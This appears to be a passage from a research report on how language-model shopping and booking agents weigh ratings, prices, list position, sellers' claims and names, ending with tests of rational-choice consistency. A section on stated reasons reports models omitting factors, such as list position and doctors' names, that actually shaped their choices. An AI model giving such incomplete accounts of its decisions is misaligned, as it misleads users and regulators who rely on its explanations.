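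The researchers preferred AMCEs to logit weights for comparing models, because logit weights also reflect how noisy each model's choices are. AMCEs have the same unit for every model, so they can be used to compare the models' behaviour, but noise still affects them. The invented systems P and Q traded price against rating at the same rate, but a $30 price rise lowered hotel A's chance of coming first much more in Q, because Q's choices were more consistent. A small AMCE can therefore mean that a model gives an attribute little weight, or that its choices are erratic. Dividing one AMCE by another largely cancels the effect of noise, which is a good reason to convert the results into dollars.

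Like the importance figures in the Trivago case, an AMCE depends on the competing hotels. The 31.6 points are an average over competitors whose ratings and prices were evenly spread, and shorter or longer lists would also change the figures.

### Ratings, price and the human evidence

| Change | Effect on the chance of recommendation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rating of 4.3 instead of 3.9 | +10.1 |
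| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.6 |
| 420 reviews instead of 45 | +2.3 |
| 2,100 reviews instead of 45 | +8.3 |
| Latest review 3 days old instead of 11 months | +1.6 |
| $189 instead of $129 | −21.4 |
| $249 instead of $129 | −30.0 |
| Eco-certified | +11.6 |
| Management responds to reviews | +0.1 |
| Chain instead of independent | −1.8 |

These are averages over all twelve models. Every model favoured higher ratings and lower prices, but the effect of eco-certification ranged from 0.2 points in one model to 29.9 in another. A high rating helped more when it was based on many reviews.

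Only the effect of management responses was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.5 to 0.7 points, and the researchers had decided in advance to treat effects smaller than 1.5 points as negligible. This is good evidence that the effect is tiny, not just a failure to detect one.

The plan predicted that the models would favour chains, on the theory that a chain is a safer choice for someone who cannot inspect the hotel. The models instead slightly favoured independent hotels. The paper still counts this among its ten supported predictions, because the statistical test checked only whether the effect differed from zero.

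The researchers compared the results with published studies of human travellers, including a 2018 meta-analysis by Yang, Park and Hu. It found that a 1% higher rating was associated with 0.888% better hotel performance, and 1% more reviews with only 0.055%. In the table, the models' response to ratings was also larger, at nearly four times their response to the number of reviews. That ratio depends heavily on the values tested, since a rating of 4.7 is only 21% higher than 3.9, while 2,100 reviews is 47 times as many as 45.

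Eco-certification influenced the models' recommendations more than evidence from human travellers would suggest. It came third, after rating and price, whereas a 2023 study by Assaker and O'Connor found that it ranked below the core attributes for people booking hotels. The average effect is somewhat inflated because a third of the requests came from the couple who cared about sustainability, but the label also had a considerable effect on recommendations for the other two travellers.

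The researchers also conclude, on weaker evidence, that the models undervalue management responses. They cite a 2017 study by Proserpio and Zervas, which found that hotels' online reputations improved after they started responding to reviews. Much of that benefit may come through higher ratings later on, but the researchers' own experiment held the rating fixed. A model that gave no weight to the line about responses could still favour a hotel whose responses had raised its rating. Comparing the models with people directly would require people to choose from the same lists, which the researchers suggest as future work.

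### The price of first place

Compared with first place, a hotel's chance of recommendation was 2.07 points lower in second place, 2.38 lower in third, 3.59 lower in fourth and 3.68 lower in fifth. The researchers averaged these and divided by the effect of a dollar:

advantage of first place = (2.07 + 2.38 + 3.59 + 3.68) / 4 = 2.93 points

effect of one dollar = 30.03 points / $120 = 0.250 points

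value of first place = 2.93 / 0.250 = $11.7 a night

The calculation treats every dollar between $129 and $249 as equally important. But the first $60 increase lowered a hotel's chance by 21.36 points, and the second by only 8.67. The answer therefore depends on which part of the price range supplies the slope:

| Price range | Points per dollar | Value of first place | Value of eco-certification |
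|---|---|---|---|
| $129 to $249 | 0.250 | $11.7 | $46 |
| $129 to $189 | 0.356 | $8.2 | $33 |
| $189 to $249 | 0.145 | $20.3 | $80 |

The published 95% confidence interval for first place, $8.6 to $14.9, covers only sampling error, and both alternative answers fall outside it. Before converting anything into dollars, the researchers planned to check that higher prices always lowered the chance of recommendation, but not that they did so at a steady rate.

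Some of the curvature comes from measuring in percentage points. The estimates imply that the models chose hotels about 37% of the time at $129, 16% at $189 and 7% at $249. Each $60 increase cut the chance by slightly more than half, which was about 21 points for the first increase and 9 for the second. In proportional terms, each extra dollar lowered the chance by about 1.4% throughout, and first place raised it by about 15%, so first place was worth roughly $10. This is a rough calculation from pooled figures, but it suggests that $11.7 is about right for the panel as a whole.

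A 4.7 rating is worth $126 more than a 3.9 rating by the same method, which exceeds the $120 range of prices in the experiment. A hotel lost 30.0 points when its price rose from $129 to $249, slightly less than the 31.6 points it gained from the higher rating. The data therefore support a value slightly above $120, but the exact figure depends on the effect of prices outside the tested range. Extending the flatter slope from the upper half of the range would give about $131.

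The values also differ between travellers:

| Dollars per night | Business traveller | Family on a budget | Sustainability-minded couple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | 152.8 | 98.2 | 135.2 |
| 2,100 reviews instead of 45 | 40.0 | 27.0 | 34.9 |
| Eco-certified | 39.3 | 36.8 | 65.4 |
| Chain instead of independent | 0.7 | −5.3 | −16.5 |
| First place | 18.8 | 7.2 | 9.5 |

The family's budget made price more important. Each dollar value is calculated by dividing a feature's effect by the effect of price, so a larger price effect lowers all of them. The family's lower figures therefore do not necessarily mean that quality had less effect on the models' choices. First place was also worth least for the family, which fits the effect of mentioning price sensitivity in ACES.

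### One model behind most of the position effect

Only Gemini 2.0 Flash strongly favoured the hotel listed first, which the average across models doesn't show. If its first-place advantage of about 26 points is measured against the average of the other positions, it recommended the first hotel about 41% of the time.

Gemini 2.0 Flash accounts for most of the average advantage. The twelve models are weighted equally, so its effect of about 26 points contributes about 2.2 of the 2.93 points. The other eleven models have an average advantage of about 0.8 points, worth around $3 a night at the pooled price slope. The headline figure of $11.7 is therefore too high for most of the models and far too low for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

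This sensitivity does not seem typical of Google's models, since the later Gemini 2.5 Flash had the smallest top-row effect in ACES. A hotel owner would need a figure for the model a customer is using to know what first place is worth.

### The reasons the models gave

The models gave a reason of one or two sentences for each recommendation. The researchers used a keyword search to count how often the models mentioned each attribute in 35,223 of these reasons. They compared the counts with each attribute's importance, defined as the range of its AMCEs divided by the sum of the ranges for all attributes.

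| Attribute | Share of measured importance | Mentions in the stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reviews | 9.4% | Rare |
| List position | 4.1% | At most 0.7% |
| Chain or independent | 2.0% | Up to 55% in one model |

The models tended to mention the most important attributes most often. The rank correlation between mentions and importance ranged from 0.59 to 0.85 across the models.

The two columns of percentages are not directly comparable. Importance adds up to 100% across attributes, but several attributes can appear in one reason. A mention also doesn't always explain the choice, because a hotel's chain may appear in a reason only as description. The 55% figure is therefore weaker evidence of a misleading explanation than it appears.

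The models' explanations left out list position. For most models this was accurate, because position hardly mattered. The omission is serious for Gemini 2.0 Flash, for which being listed first was nearly as valuable as a top rating was for the average model.

Asking the models to give their reason before choosing also made little difference; the measured effects changed by at most 0.8 points.

### Reliability of the estimates

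The main results changed little when the researchers varied the presentation. Across the nine prompt wordings, the standard deviation of each effect was at most 1.5 points. Rewriting the hotel descriptions as web search results changed the effects by at most 1.3 points.

The choice of models is a bigger concern. Three of the twelve are small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, and each counts as much in the averages as the strongest Claude model. Several others were old by the time the paper appeared on 16 June 2026. Google's release notes for developers show that it shut down Gemini 1.5 Pro on 29 September 2025 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model with the large position effect, on 1 June 2026. Google Cloud, its service for businesses, had retired its last version of Gemini 1.5 Pro a few days before the September shutdown.

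Claude Fable 5, also in the panel, became publicly available only on 9 June 2026, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026), so the twelve models were never all publicly available at the same time. The researchers may have collected the data over many months or had access some other way, but they give no collection dates. The raw answers are available only on request, so readers cannot easily check them.

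The researchers showed 108 of the lists to eleven of the models five times each. Eight models, including all the Claude and Gemini ones, picked the same hotel from a given list all five times, even at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random a model's output is). This consistency affects what the AMCEs mean, though they remain valid because they average over thousands of different lists. A 38% chance for a top-rated hotel means that the models recommend it for 38% of lists, not that 38% of the travellers who ask about a given list will have it recommended to them.

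The researchers also report that lowering the temperature to 0 barely changed the trade-offs between attributes. This is a weak test for a model that already gives the same answer every time. According to OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports the temperature setting. If the same is true of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which were in the panel, the two temperature conditions were identical for those models.

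One planned check failed. The researchers expected the 40 hotel names to make no difference, but some names did better than others (p < 0.001), so the models evidently responded to something in them. The researchers describe the effect of each name as small, and random assignment keeps it from distorting the other results.

Two of the three researchers work for Fandaqah, a Saudi travel and hospitality company that also paid for the computing. They disclose this in the paper, and nothing in the results obviously favours the company.

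### Which hotels reach the list

The experiment starts with five hotels already on the list. A real assistant must first find or think of candidates, and this stage can matter more than the final choice. Suppose hotel A appears on half of an assistant's lists and is chosen from 20% of those, while the better-rated hotel B appears on 5% and is chosen from 40% of those. Hotel A then gets 10% of all recommendations and hotel B only 2%.

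*Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ChoiceEval, a method that lets the model name its own candidates. The researchers defined nine types of consumer, such as budget-conscious or health-focused, and had GPT-4o write 23 questions for each type on each of ten topics. In March 2025 they put the questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, starting a new chat each time. They then had GPT-4o extract up to five recommendations from each answer, ran the extraction five times, and kept the names that came up most often.

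One of the topics was hotel chains, with 207 questions:

| Model | Answers with Marriott in the top five | US chains for each European one | US chains for each Asian one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 64.4% | 5.1 | 12.7 |
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.5% | 3.3 | 6.4 |

The last two columns convert the study's logarithmic measure into ordinary ratios. They do not support the paper's claim that the ratios for GPT and Gemini approach or exceed 7 to 1 in every comparison.

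Rienecker and colleagues interpret the pattern as a bias towards American companies, but this is uncertain for hotels. They point to strong Asian groups such as Shangri-La, but do not compare the recommendations with each group's number of rooms or bookings. Marriott is one of the world's largest hotel companies, so a model that simply named the best-known chains would also name it often. The questions were also all in English, which a model might reasonably treat as a sign that the customer was American. The evidence is stronger for running shoes, where only four of the ten biggest brands by sales are American but American brands made up most of the models' top suggestions.

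This is consistent with the small penalty for chains in the hotel experiment, which described some hotels as part of an international chain without naming it and so could not measure the effect of a famous brand. ChoiceEval asked about chains, which excluded independent hotels, and it did not control prices or ratings. It can show that Marriott comes up often, but not how large a discount a lesser-known chain would need to replace it.

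### The same design applied to doctors

*Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (Gillani and Baig, 2026), by two of the researchers behind the hotel experiment, applies almost the same design to family doctors. Six small open-weight models and GPT-4o-mini chose among five invented doctors whose ratings, fees, experience and other attributes varied at random. The doctors' names also varied, to suggest different genders and ethnicities. The researchers excluded a small reasoning model because it used up its output limit before answering.

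| Change | Effect (percentage points) | Equivalent fee per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.4 | $157 |
| Fee of $190 instead of $90 | −20.0 | – |
| 400 reviews instead of 12 | +8.4 | $42 |
| Practice responds to feedback | +2.1 | $10 |
| Female name instead of male | +2.5 | $12.50 |
| South Asian name instead of White | +2.9 | $14 |
| Hispanic name instead of White | +2.8 | $14 |
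| Black name instead of White | +1.3 | $7 |
| East Asian name instead of White | +0.3 | $1 |
| First place instead of a lower one | +2.3 | $11 |

For doctors, a top rating has almost the same effect as it does for hotels. The average value of first place is also similar, but it is misleading in a different way, because doctors in second and third place did as well as those in first. The whole disadvantage fell on fourth place (3.3 points) and fifth (6.2), so it is more accurate to call the effect a penalty for being at the bottom of the list.

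The conversion into dollars is also less reliable than for hotels. Fees varied by only $100, so the $157 estimate for a top rating is well outside that range. The same method gives $366 for a patient who was new in town, because the fee had little effect on the models' recommendations for that patient. For an uninsured patient, it gives $47 for a top rating and nothing for first place.

The effects of the names are the opposite of the usual pattern of discrimination. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that employers called back applicants with typically White names 50% more often than otherwise identical applicants with typically Black names. Gillani and Baig suggest that training meant to make models fair may have overcorrected, though they did not test this.

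It is also unclear how far the results reflect gender and ethnicity rather than the particular names used. The study used four first names and four surnames for each combination of gender and ethnicity. As with the hotels, a check found that individual names made a difference, this time among names meant to signal the same group. Some names may do better because they are more familiar or because they resemble doctors' names in the training data. Another set of names could give different results, and the published margins of error do not include this uncertainty.

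Whatever the cause, the models did not reveal it. They mentioned gender or ethnicity in no more than 0.03% of their reasons, and declined to choose in only 0.39% of cases. Unlike a model that doesn't mention a position effect it barely has, these models left out something that had changed their choices, and a regulator who relied on their explanations would have missed it.

Gillani and Baig write that they had no API access to frontier models when they collected the data, although the hotel paper reports thousands of API calls to four Claude models. They ran a small pilot with four Claude models inside a coding tool, using 50 of the lists. The models chose doctors with East Asian names 31–36% of the time and those with White names 12–19% of the time. The main experiment did not show this pattern. All four models saw the same 50 lists, so their agreement adds little evidence that the names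 caused the difference. If the doctors with East Asian names in those lists happened to have better ratings or lower fees, all four models would have favoured them.

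## Sellers' claims: measuring influence on AI shoppers as a price premium

Any seller can add the words "best-selling" to a listing more easily than a hotel can raise its guest rating. One way to measure the effect of such a claim is to show an AI shopping agent two products that are identical except that one carries the claim, and count how often the agent picks that one. But if two claims each work every time, both score 100%, and the test cannot show which is stronger.

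In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, an audit from October 2026, Felix Buecheler, Gerardo Berbeglia and Mingyu Guo asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between otherwise identical headphones. It always recommended the ones with the added sentence "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers". It still recommended the ones with an added sentence 99% of the time when that sentence said only that each unit had a printed serial number.

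Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, had already tried to express the value of claims in money. They had three language models choose between a famous skincare brand and an invented one. In one experiment the invented brand had a lower price, and in another it had the same price but claimed support from experts or clinical trials. By comparing how often it won in each, they estimated that the claim was worth a 15.3% discount. This estimate still depends on win rates, so it is limited by the same ceiling. With Gemini 3 Flash, the invented brand won 99% of the time when it made the claim.

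### Raising the price until the claim stops working

The 2026 audit instead makes the claim and the price compete in the same trial. The researchers prepared six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines. The two products in a pair had the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications. The test then has four steps:

1. Add one sentence to the description of one product.
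2. Ask the model which product it would recommend to a customer, with "Left" or "Right" as the only permitted answers.
3. Raise the price of the product with the claim to 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 18 and finally 26% above its rival's.
4. Find the premium at which the model recommends that product half the time.

This premium is the claim's price-equivalent. In plain notation:

S(g) = share of trials in which the model picks the product with the claim when it costs g% more

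price-equivalent = the smallest g at which S(g) is 50% or less

The share is an average over the six pairs and over four equally common arrangements, which vary which product carries the claim and which comes first. The researchers asked about each pair 24 times at each of eight prices, so testing one claim took 6 × 8 × 24 = 1,152 trials. The main audit had 113,472 trials on seven models.

Two invented claims show how the calculation works:

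| Price premium | 0% | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 12% | 18% | 26% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim A | 100% | 98% | 95% | 88% | 74% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| Claim B | 100% | 30% | 8% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claim A's share passes 50% somewhere between premiums of 12% and 18%. A straight line between those two points gives:

12 + (56 − 50) / (56 − 32) × 6 = 13.5%

The same method gives 1.4% for claim B. On $100 headphones, claim A offsets a price difference of $13.50 and claim B offsets $1.40, although each claim won every choice when prices were equal.

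Sometimes the audit cannot give an exact price-equivalent. If the model still chooses the product with the claim more often at a premium of 26%, the audit shows only that the price-equivalent is higher than 26%. If the model chooses that product less often even at equal prices, the price-equivalent is zero or less, and measuring how far below zero it falls would require testing discounts, which the audit did not do. If the share stays at 50% at every price, there is no single premium at which the model switches from one product to the other.

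### A different order of strength

The table shows the results for GPT-4o choosing headphones.

| Sentence added | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 67% | 0.7% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 70% | 1.3% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 100% | 21.4% |
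| "Recommended by audio experts." | 100% | 19.8% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| Each unit has a printed serial number | 99% | 2.0% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | 72% | 22.3% |

Six conditions won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Five are in the table. The sixth tested the claim about 10,000 customers against a dull sentence of the same length. Its price-equivalent was still 10.6%, so GPT-4o was responding mainly to the claim's content, not to the extra text.

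The choice rate and the price-equivalent can also rank claims in opposite orders. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product said to be running out 95% of the time and the one said to be kept by nine in ten buyers 72% of the time, but it abandoned the first at a premium of 1.6% and the second at 22.3%. The order reverses because the price-equivalent also depends on how fast the choice rate falls as the price rises. With the scarcity notice, the rate starts high but drops at once, while with the claim about buyers it starts lower but hardly falls.

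The two contests differed slightly, because the rival of the product that buyers keep carried the sentence "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" and the scarce product's rival had no extra sentence. The reversal still shows that a high choice rate is a poor guide to how much extra an agent will let its user pay.

The percentages are approximate. The premium for the claim about 10,000 customers ranged from 10% to more than 26% across the six pairs of headphones, and its average varied between 10.2% and 17.7% depending on how the question was worded. A gap as large as the one between 2% and 13% is reliable, but the one between 19.8% and 21.4% is not. Results for coffee machines were similar once the researchers replaced "audio experts" with "coffee experts", which raised the value of the recommendation from 1.9% to 21.6%.

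### Differences between models

| Model | Picks the dearer of two identical products at +10% | 10,000 customers | Expert recommendation | 9 in 10 keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 12.9% | 19.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 13.4% | 14.0% | 0.0% |
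| Nova Micro | 44% | Over 110% | 1.9% | Over 110% |
| Jev | 0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

The last three columns are price-equivalents for headphones. They depend on the model's sensitivity to price as well as on the claim's influence, as do the trade-offs from logit weights in ACES. For Amazon's Nova Micro, which barely reacts to price, the researchers found no crossing for two of the claims even at more than double the rival's price.

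The researchers say expert recommendations have a low value for Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it responds steeply to price. That cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o responds just as steeply when the products are identical, yet its figure is twelve times as high. The 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the third column also depends on averaging across products, since it comes from combining all six pairs before finding the crossing. Taken separately, the pairs had a median of 10.0% and ranged from zero to over 26%.

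A low-stock notice was worth a price premium of at most 2% on any model for which the researchers could estimate it. At equal prices, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the product with the notice only 19% of the time, so the notice made the model less likely to choose it.

Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, is a different kind of model that cannot write text. Almeida (2026) explains in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that software gives it a situation and a fixed set of possible answers, and it returns an answer with probabilities. The researchers counted the product with the higher probability as Jev's choice. Several claims again won every choice at equal prices but differed in how often they won once the price rose, so this ceiling is not limited to models that generate text.

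Most claims did not affect Jev's choices, but the one about 100,000 customers offset a price premium of 15.4% on average. It offset more than 26% when the product was shown first and only 4.2% when it was shown second. When the researchers sent the same product details as structured data instead of a written prompt, the premium offset by the claim about 10,000 customers rose from 2.0% to 10.8%.

### A fixed habit that looks like indifference

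Balancing the order of the products keeps position from favouring either one, but it can hide a model that chooses by position alone. Suppose a model always recommends the first product. The product with the claim comes first in half the trials, so the model picks it exactly half the time, at every price. A model that chose at random would also pick it about half the time. The auditor can tell the two models apart only by separating the trials by position. The first model picks the product with the claim every time it is listed first and never when it is listed second, while the random model stays near 50% in both positions.

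Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, chose the first product in about 97% of trials, so the researchers could not estimate any price-equivalents for it. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, found the same bias in this model with hotels. He had 28 language models choose between real New York hotels, showing each pair in both orders. Five of the models took the first hotel 88–100% of the time, and he excluded them before estimating preferences. A booking site that set the order would determine nearly all of these five models' choices.

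The audit also put a price on the first position. With two identical products and no claims, every model almost always chose the first one when the prices were equal. The researchers then raised the price of the first product until the model chose it only half the time:

| Model | Value of first position |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% |
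| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% |
| Nova Micro, Llama 3.1 8B | Over 80% |

For the four most price-sensitive models, a product's position in the list does little more than break ties. A site could use position to sell a product that costs slightly more, but not one that costs 10% more. With the two models that ignore price, the site could charge almost anything for the product it listed first.

These values apply to two short text descriptions shown together. When a model saw the products in a screenshot, it still chose the first one 78% of the time at a 30% price premium.

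### Price as a tiebreaker

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, the 17-model study by Cherep, Ma and colleagues, used a more realistic task in 2025. Each agent had two product pages open in a browser and had to add the better product to the basket. The researchers used software to change prices or insert one of ten persuasive sentences, such as "This product is a best seller!", before the agent saw the pages.

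The researchers ran three versions of the experiment, each with 50 pairs of products. The first used the original pairs, which had similar but usually unequal ratings and prices. The second used new pairs with identical ratings, and the third used those same new pairs with their prices made identical too. The table gives the change in a product's chance of selection, in percentage points.

| Model | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, same ratings | Persuasive sentence | Persuasive sentence, same ratings and prices |
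|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |

An effect of 93.2 points means that Llama 4 Maverick bought the cheaper product about 97% of the time. For 12 of the 17 models, the effect of a lower price grew by at least 17 points when the ratings were equal. The researchers suggest that many agents follow a hierarchical decision rule in which they compare ratings first, turn to price if the ratings are equal, and respond most to persuasive sentences when the products match on both.

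Some models did not fit the pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 responded less to price when ratings were equal, and GPT-4.1 Nano almost always picked the product it viewed first.

The first two versions also used different products, which weakens the comparison between them. The original pairs were adjacent when the researchers sorted the products by price, while the new pairs could be up to ten places apart and may have had larger price gaps. A further test suggests that larger gaps were not the main cause of the difference in results, because a bigger gap had little extra effect once one product was clearly cheaper.

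The order effects differ from those in the price-equivalent audit. When ratings were equal, most of the 17 models favoured the product they viewed second. GPT-4o favoured the second by 26.5 points, although in the audit it chose the first of two identical products. An agent that opens one page after another may behave differently from one that reads both descriptions at once.

### Why such rules trouble additive models

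A conditional logit adds up weighted attributes, so a large enough advantage in one can always make up for a disadvantage in another. A step-by-step rule, which economists call lexicographic, does not allow this. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) defines a version that ignores small differences:

choose the left option if its advantage on the deciding attribute is larger than ε

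Here ε is the smallest difference that the chooser notices.

The measured effect of price can change with the selection of products, even if the agent's rule stays the same. Suppose an agent always buys the higher-rated product and considers price only if the ratings are equal. Suppose also that the higher-rated product is equally likely to be the cheaper or the more expensive one. If ratings are equal in 10% of pairs, the agent buys the cheaper product in all of those and in half of the rest, or 55% of the time. The measured price effect is 55 − 45 = 10 points. If ratings are equal in half of the pairs, the agent buys the cheaper product 75% of the time and the effect is 50 points.

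Converting ratings into money makes the problem worse. No discount would persuade this agent to accept a lower rating, so an extra star has no dollar value for it. A logit fitted to a mix of choices with equal and unequal ratings would still produce a dollar value, as would the AMCEs that gave dollar values for hotels. That value would depend largely on how often the ratings were equal.

The price-equivalent audit avoids part of the problem because it does not assume a fixed weight on price. When the researchers fitted logit curves, the log-odds that GPT-4o would choose the more expensive product fell by about 1.1 for each percentage point of premium when neither product had a claim, but by only about 0.3 with the claim about 10,000 customers. GPT-4o apparently gave price much less weight once it had another reason to choose, and using a single price weight for all the claims would have hidden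 this difference.

Rouwendal and de Blaeij show in *Inconsistent and Lexicographic Choices in Stated Preference Analysis* that an ordinary logit can produce choices that look lexicographic, so such choices do not prove that the chooser follows a lexicographic rule. If the weight on ratings is large and every price gap in the test is small, the better-rated product is chosen every time under either model. Researchers who study people have often removed such answers from their data, but Hess, Rose and Polak (2010) found in *Non-Trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data* that how they remove them can change the results.

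Larger price gaps help distinguish an additive model from a threshold rule. Under an additive model, widening the gap should keep making the cheaper product more attractive until it wins nearly every time. In the 17-model study the effect levelled off early, which is more consistent with a threshold rule. In Kireyev's hotel data, the pattern differed between models. For two small models, price made no difference up to about $200 a night, but above that, more expensive hotels were less appealing. For GPT-5.4, a hotel's appeal fell fairly steadily as its price rose. An auditor therefore has to check how each model's response changes with price before summarising it with one weight.

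A user's instructions can change which attribute most influences an agent's choice. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user highly valued expert recommendations, the agents followed the persuasive sentence almost every time, and price and ratings lost most of their influence. The sentence had hardly any effect when the agents were told that the user distrusted experts.

### Comparison with people

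The researchers also gave the original 50 pairs to 30 people, each of whom made 50 choices. A higher rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by 5.0 percentage points, a lower price by 9.4 and a persuasive sentence by 9.9. The measured effects, including that of order, averaged about 7 points for people and between 13 and 31 for the models.

With only 30 participants, the estimated effects of price and ratings on people's choices were too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so they don't show that people hardly care about either. People also have different tastes, and one person who wants the cheapest headphones partly cancels out another who wants the best-looking ones, whereas all 1,500 of a model's answers come from the same model. Any inattentive answers would make the human effects smaller still.

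The comparison is more useful as a warning about scale. If one sentence changes which product a widely used model picks, the seller may gain most of the customers who rely on that model, rather than the few in a hundred the sentence might persuade directly.

### Information or presentation

A strong response to a seller's claim can be reasonable. If 10,000 customers really did choose a product, that is some evidence that it is good, and an agent should give it some weight. The price-equivalent of 12.9% combines the effect of this evidence with the effect of the wording, and the audit does not establish how much weight would be right. Responding to "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", one of the most effective sentences in the 17-model study, can also be reasonable, since a second bar of chocolate is worth having. But the offer also had a large effect on choices between mirrors, which is harder to justify.

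A claim's value as information depends on whether it is true, which the agents in these experiments could not check. Chu and Hou invented the clinical evidence in their listings, and the agents still chose those products most of the time. Claude Sonnet chose the invented brand 55% of the time when the claim was moderate but only 9% when it was aggressive, whereas GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 69% to 93%.

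A claim is also weaker evidence when every seller makes it. In another of their experiments, a famous brand competed with nine invented ones. Its share of recommendations fell from 100% to 19.8% when one rival used the language of expert authority, but was 93.8% when all nine did. A price-equivalent measured against a rival with no claim may therefore overstate what the claim is worth in a market where many sellers make it.

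Presentation is easier to judge, because the researchers can hold the information constant and change only its form. GPT-4o treated "25% of shoppers" and "1 in 4 shoppers" as equivalent, with a price-equivalent of zero, and did the same with ratings of 4.8 out of 5 and 9.6 out of 10. But it accepted a 22.3% premium for headphones described as kept by nine in ten buyers over headphones described as returned by one in ten. Both descriptions give the same return rate, so this is much clearer evidence of bias than the response to best-seller claims. Llama 3.3 70B and Jev were indifferent between the two descriptions.

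The audit tested only one pair of sentences of this kind, and other wordings could give different results, but a smaller experiment with GPT-4o supports the same conclusion. The researchers had another model rewrite one product description twelve times without changing its facts or claims, and the price-equivalent ranged from 2.3% to 8.0%. A seller with nothing new to say about a product could still gain several percent in price by testing different versions of the text.

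## Language models' decisions: do they fit any single objective?

Rewording a product description without changing its facts altered how much extra GPT-4o would let a user pay, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed objective. A conditional logit would still fit weights to these choices, as it would to any others, but the weights describe an objective only if the choices are consistent with one another. Economists have worked out the conditions for such consistency, and researchers now test language models against them.

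### What a consistent objective requires

In *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs*, Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025) set out two standard conditions. Completeness means that, given any two options, the chooser either prefers one or ranks them equally. Transitivity means that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. If choices among a limited number of options meet both conditions, they fit a single ranking, possibly with ties.

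A sensible-looking rule can break the second condition. For example, a booking agent might compare two hotels at a time and choose the one with the higher rating, unless the ratings differ by less than 0.3, in which case it chooses the cheaper one.

| Hotel | Rating | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.7 | $160 |
| B | 4.5 | $130 |
| C | 4.3 | $100 |

The agent picks B over A and C over B, because the ratings are close and the price decides. But it picks A over C, because those ratings differ by 0.4. If U is a hotel's utility, a fixed ranking would need all of these to be true:

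U(B) > U(A), U(C) > U(B) and U(A) > U(C)

The first two imply that U(C) is greater than U(A), which contradicts the third, so no ranking explains the three choices. A conditional logit with a separate utility for each hotel would still return estimates. Because each hotel wins one comparison and loses one, it would give all three the same utility and predict a 50% chance in every pair, although the rule is deterministic.

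Such an agent could also lose money. If it would pay $1 to switch from hotel A to B, $1 to switch from B to C and $1 to switch from C to A, it would be back at A after three trades with $3 less. Economists call this a money pump.

A third condition is independence from irrelevant options: adding an option the agent does not choose should leave its choice unchanged. An agent that picks A from A and B, but picks B when C is added, also has no fixed ranking. The conditional logit makes a stronger assumption, that the odds of choosing one option over another stay constant whatever other options are available.

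When an agent buys quantities of several goods within a budget, economists use the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) to check whether its choices are consistent. Buying basket X when basket Y costs no more reveals a preference for X over Y. Under the axiom, if a purchase, or a chain of purchases, reveals a preference for X over Y, the agent must never buy Y when X is strictly cheaper. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the idea to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938.

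Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies this axiom if and only if some continuous, increasing utility function explains all of them. A failure therefore rules out every such function without the analyst having to guess its form, while a pass shows only that at least one fits. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) points out that a consistent shopper behaves as if maximising a utility function, but does not do so consciously.

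An invented agent that buys drinks for an office shows how the test works:

| Day | Coffee | Tea | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 coffees, 4 teas | $10 | $8 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 coffees, 2 teas | $10 | $8 |

On each day, the agent could have bought the other day's basket and kept $2, so its two purchases reveal opposite preferences between the baskets.

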